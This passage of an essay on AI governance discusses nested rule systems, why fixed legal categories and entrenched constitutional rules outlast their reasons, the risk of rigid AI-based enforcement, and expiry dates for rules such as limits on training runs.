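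Nested systems like those Ostrom described could keep the shared part small. Countries and companies could go on using AI in their own ways, under a common limit on the few activities that could harm everyone. Someone would still have to decide which activities those are. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that regulation tends to lock in categories that stop fitting as technology changes. A law that calls all AI in insurance "high-risk", for instance, covers software that reads scanned forms as well as software that decides who gets insured.

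### Frameworks that outlast their reasons

In the last volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1979), even Hayek proposed a design, a constitution with a special assembly to write general rules. Citizens would vote for it once in their lives, in the year they turned 45, and choose people of their own age to serve for fifteen years. He wanted members who wouldn't have to please anyone to be re-elected. The scheme leaves people free to live as they like under the rules, but it relies on quite a detailed guess about how politicians behave.

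Such guesses can last a long time. The American constitution gives each state two senators and forbids anyone to take away a state's equal vote without its consent. Its framers agreed on equal representation to settle a dispute between the thirteen states of the time. In 1790 Virginia had about thirteen times as many people as Delaware. The rule still applies now that California has nearly seventy times as many people as Wyoming.

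Forethought's list of conditions for viatopia includes enough stability that its structures "cannot be easily overturned". MacAskill has a good reason for this, since a society that wants to keep its options open has to stop a would-be dictator from closing them. But anything strong enough to do that could also protect a bad rule from people who have noticed it is bad. AI would make this worse if governments used it for enforcement. In the 1920s, many Americans ignored the ban on alcohol and many police officers let them, and this helped get the ban repealed. An AI that enforced every rule as written would remove that way of finding out that a rule had failed.

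Rule-makers could give each rule an expiry date, so that it lapses unless people vote to renew it. That would suit reporting duties and audits, which a government could bring back within months. It would be riskier for a limit on dangerous training runs, because anyone who wanted to exceed it would know how long to wait.
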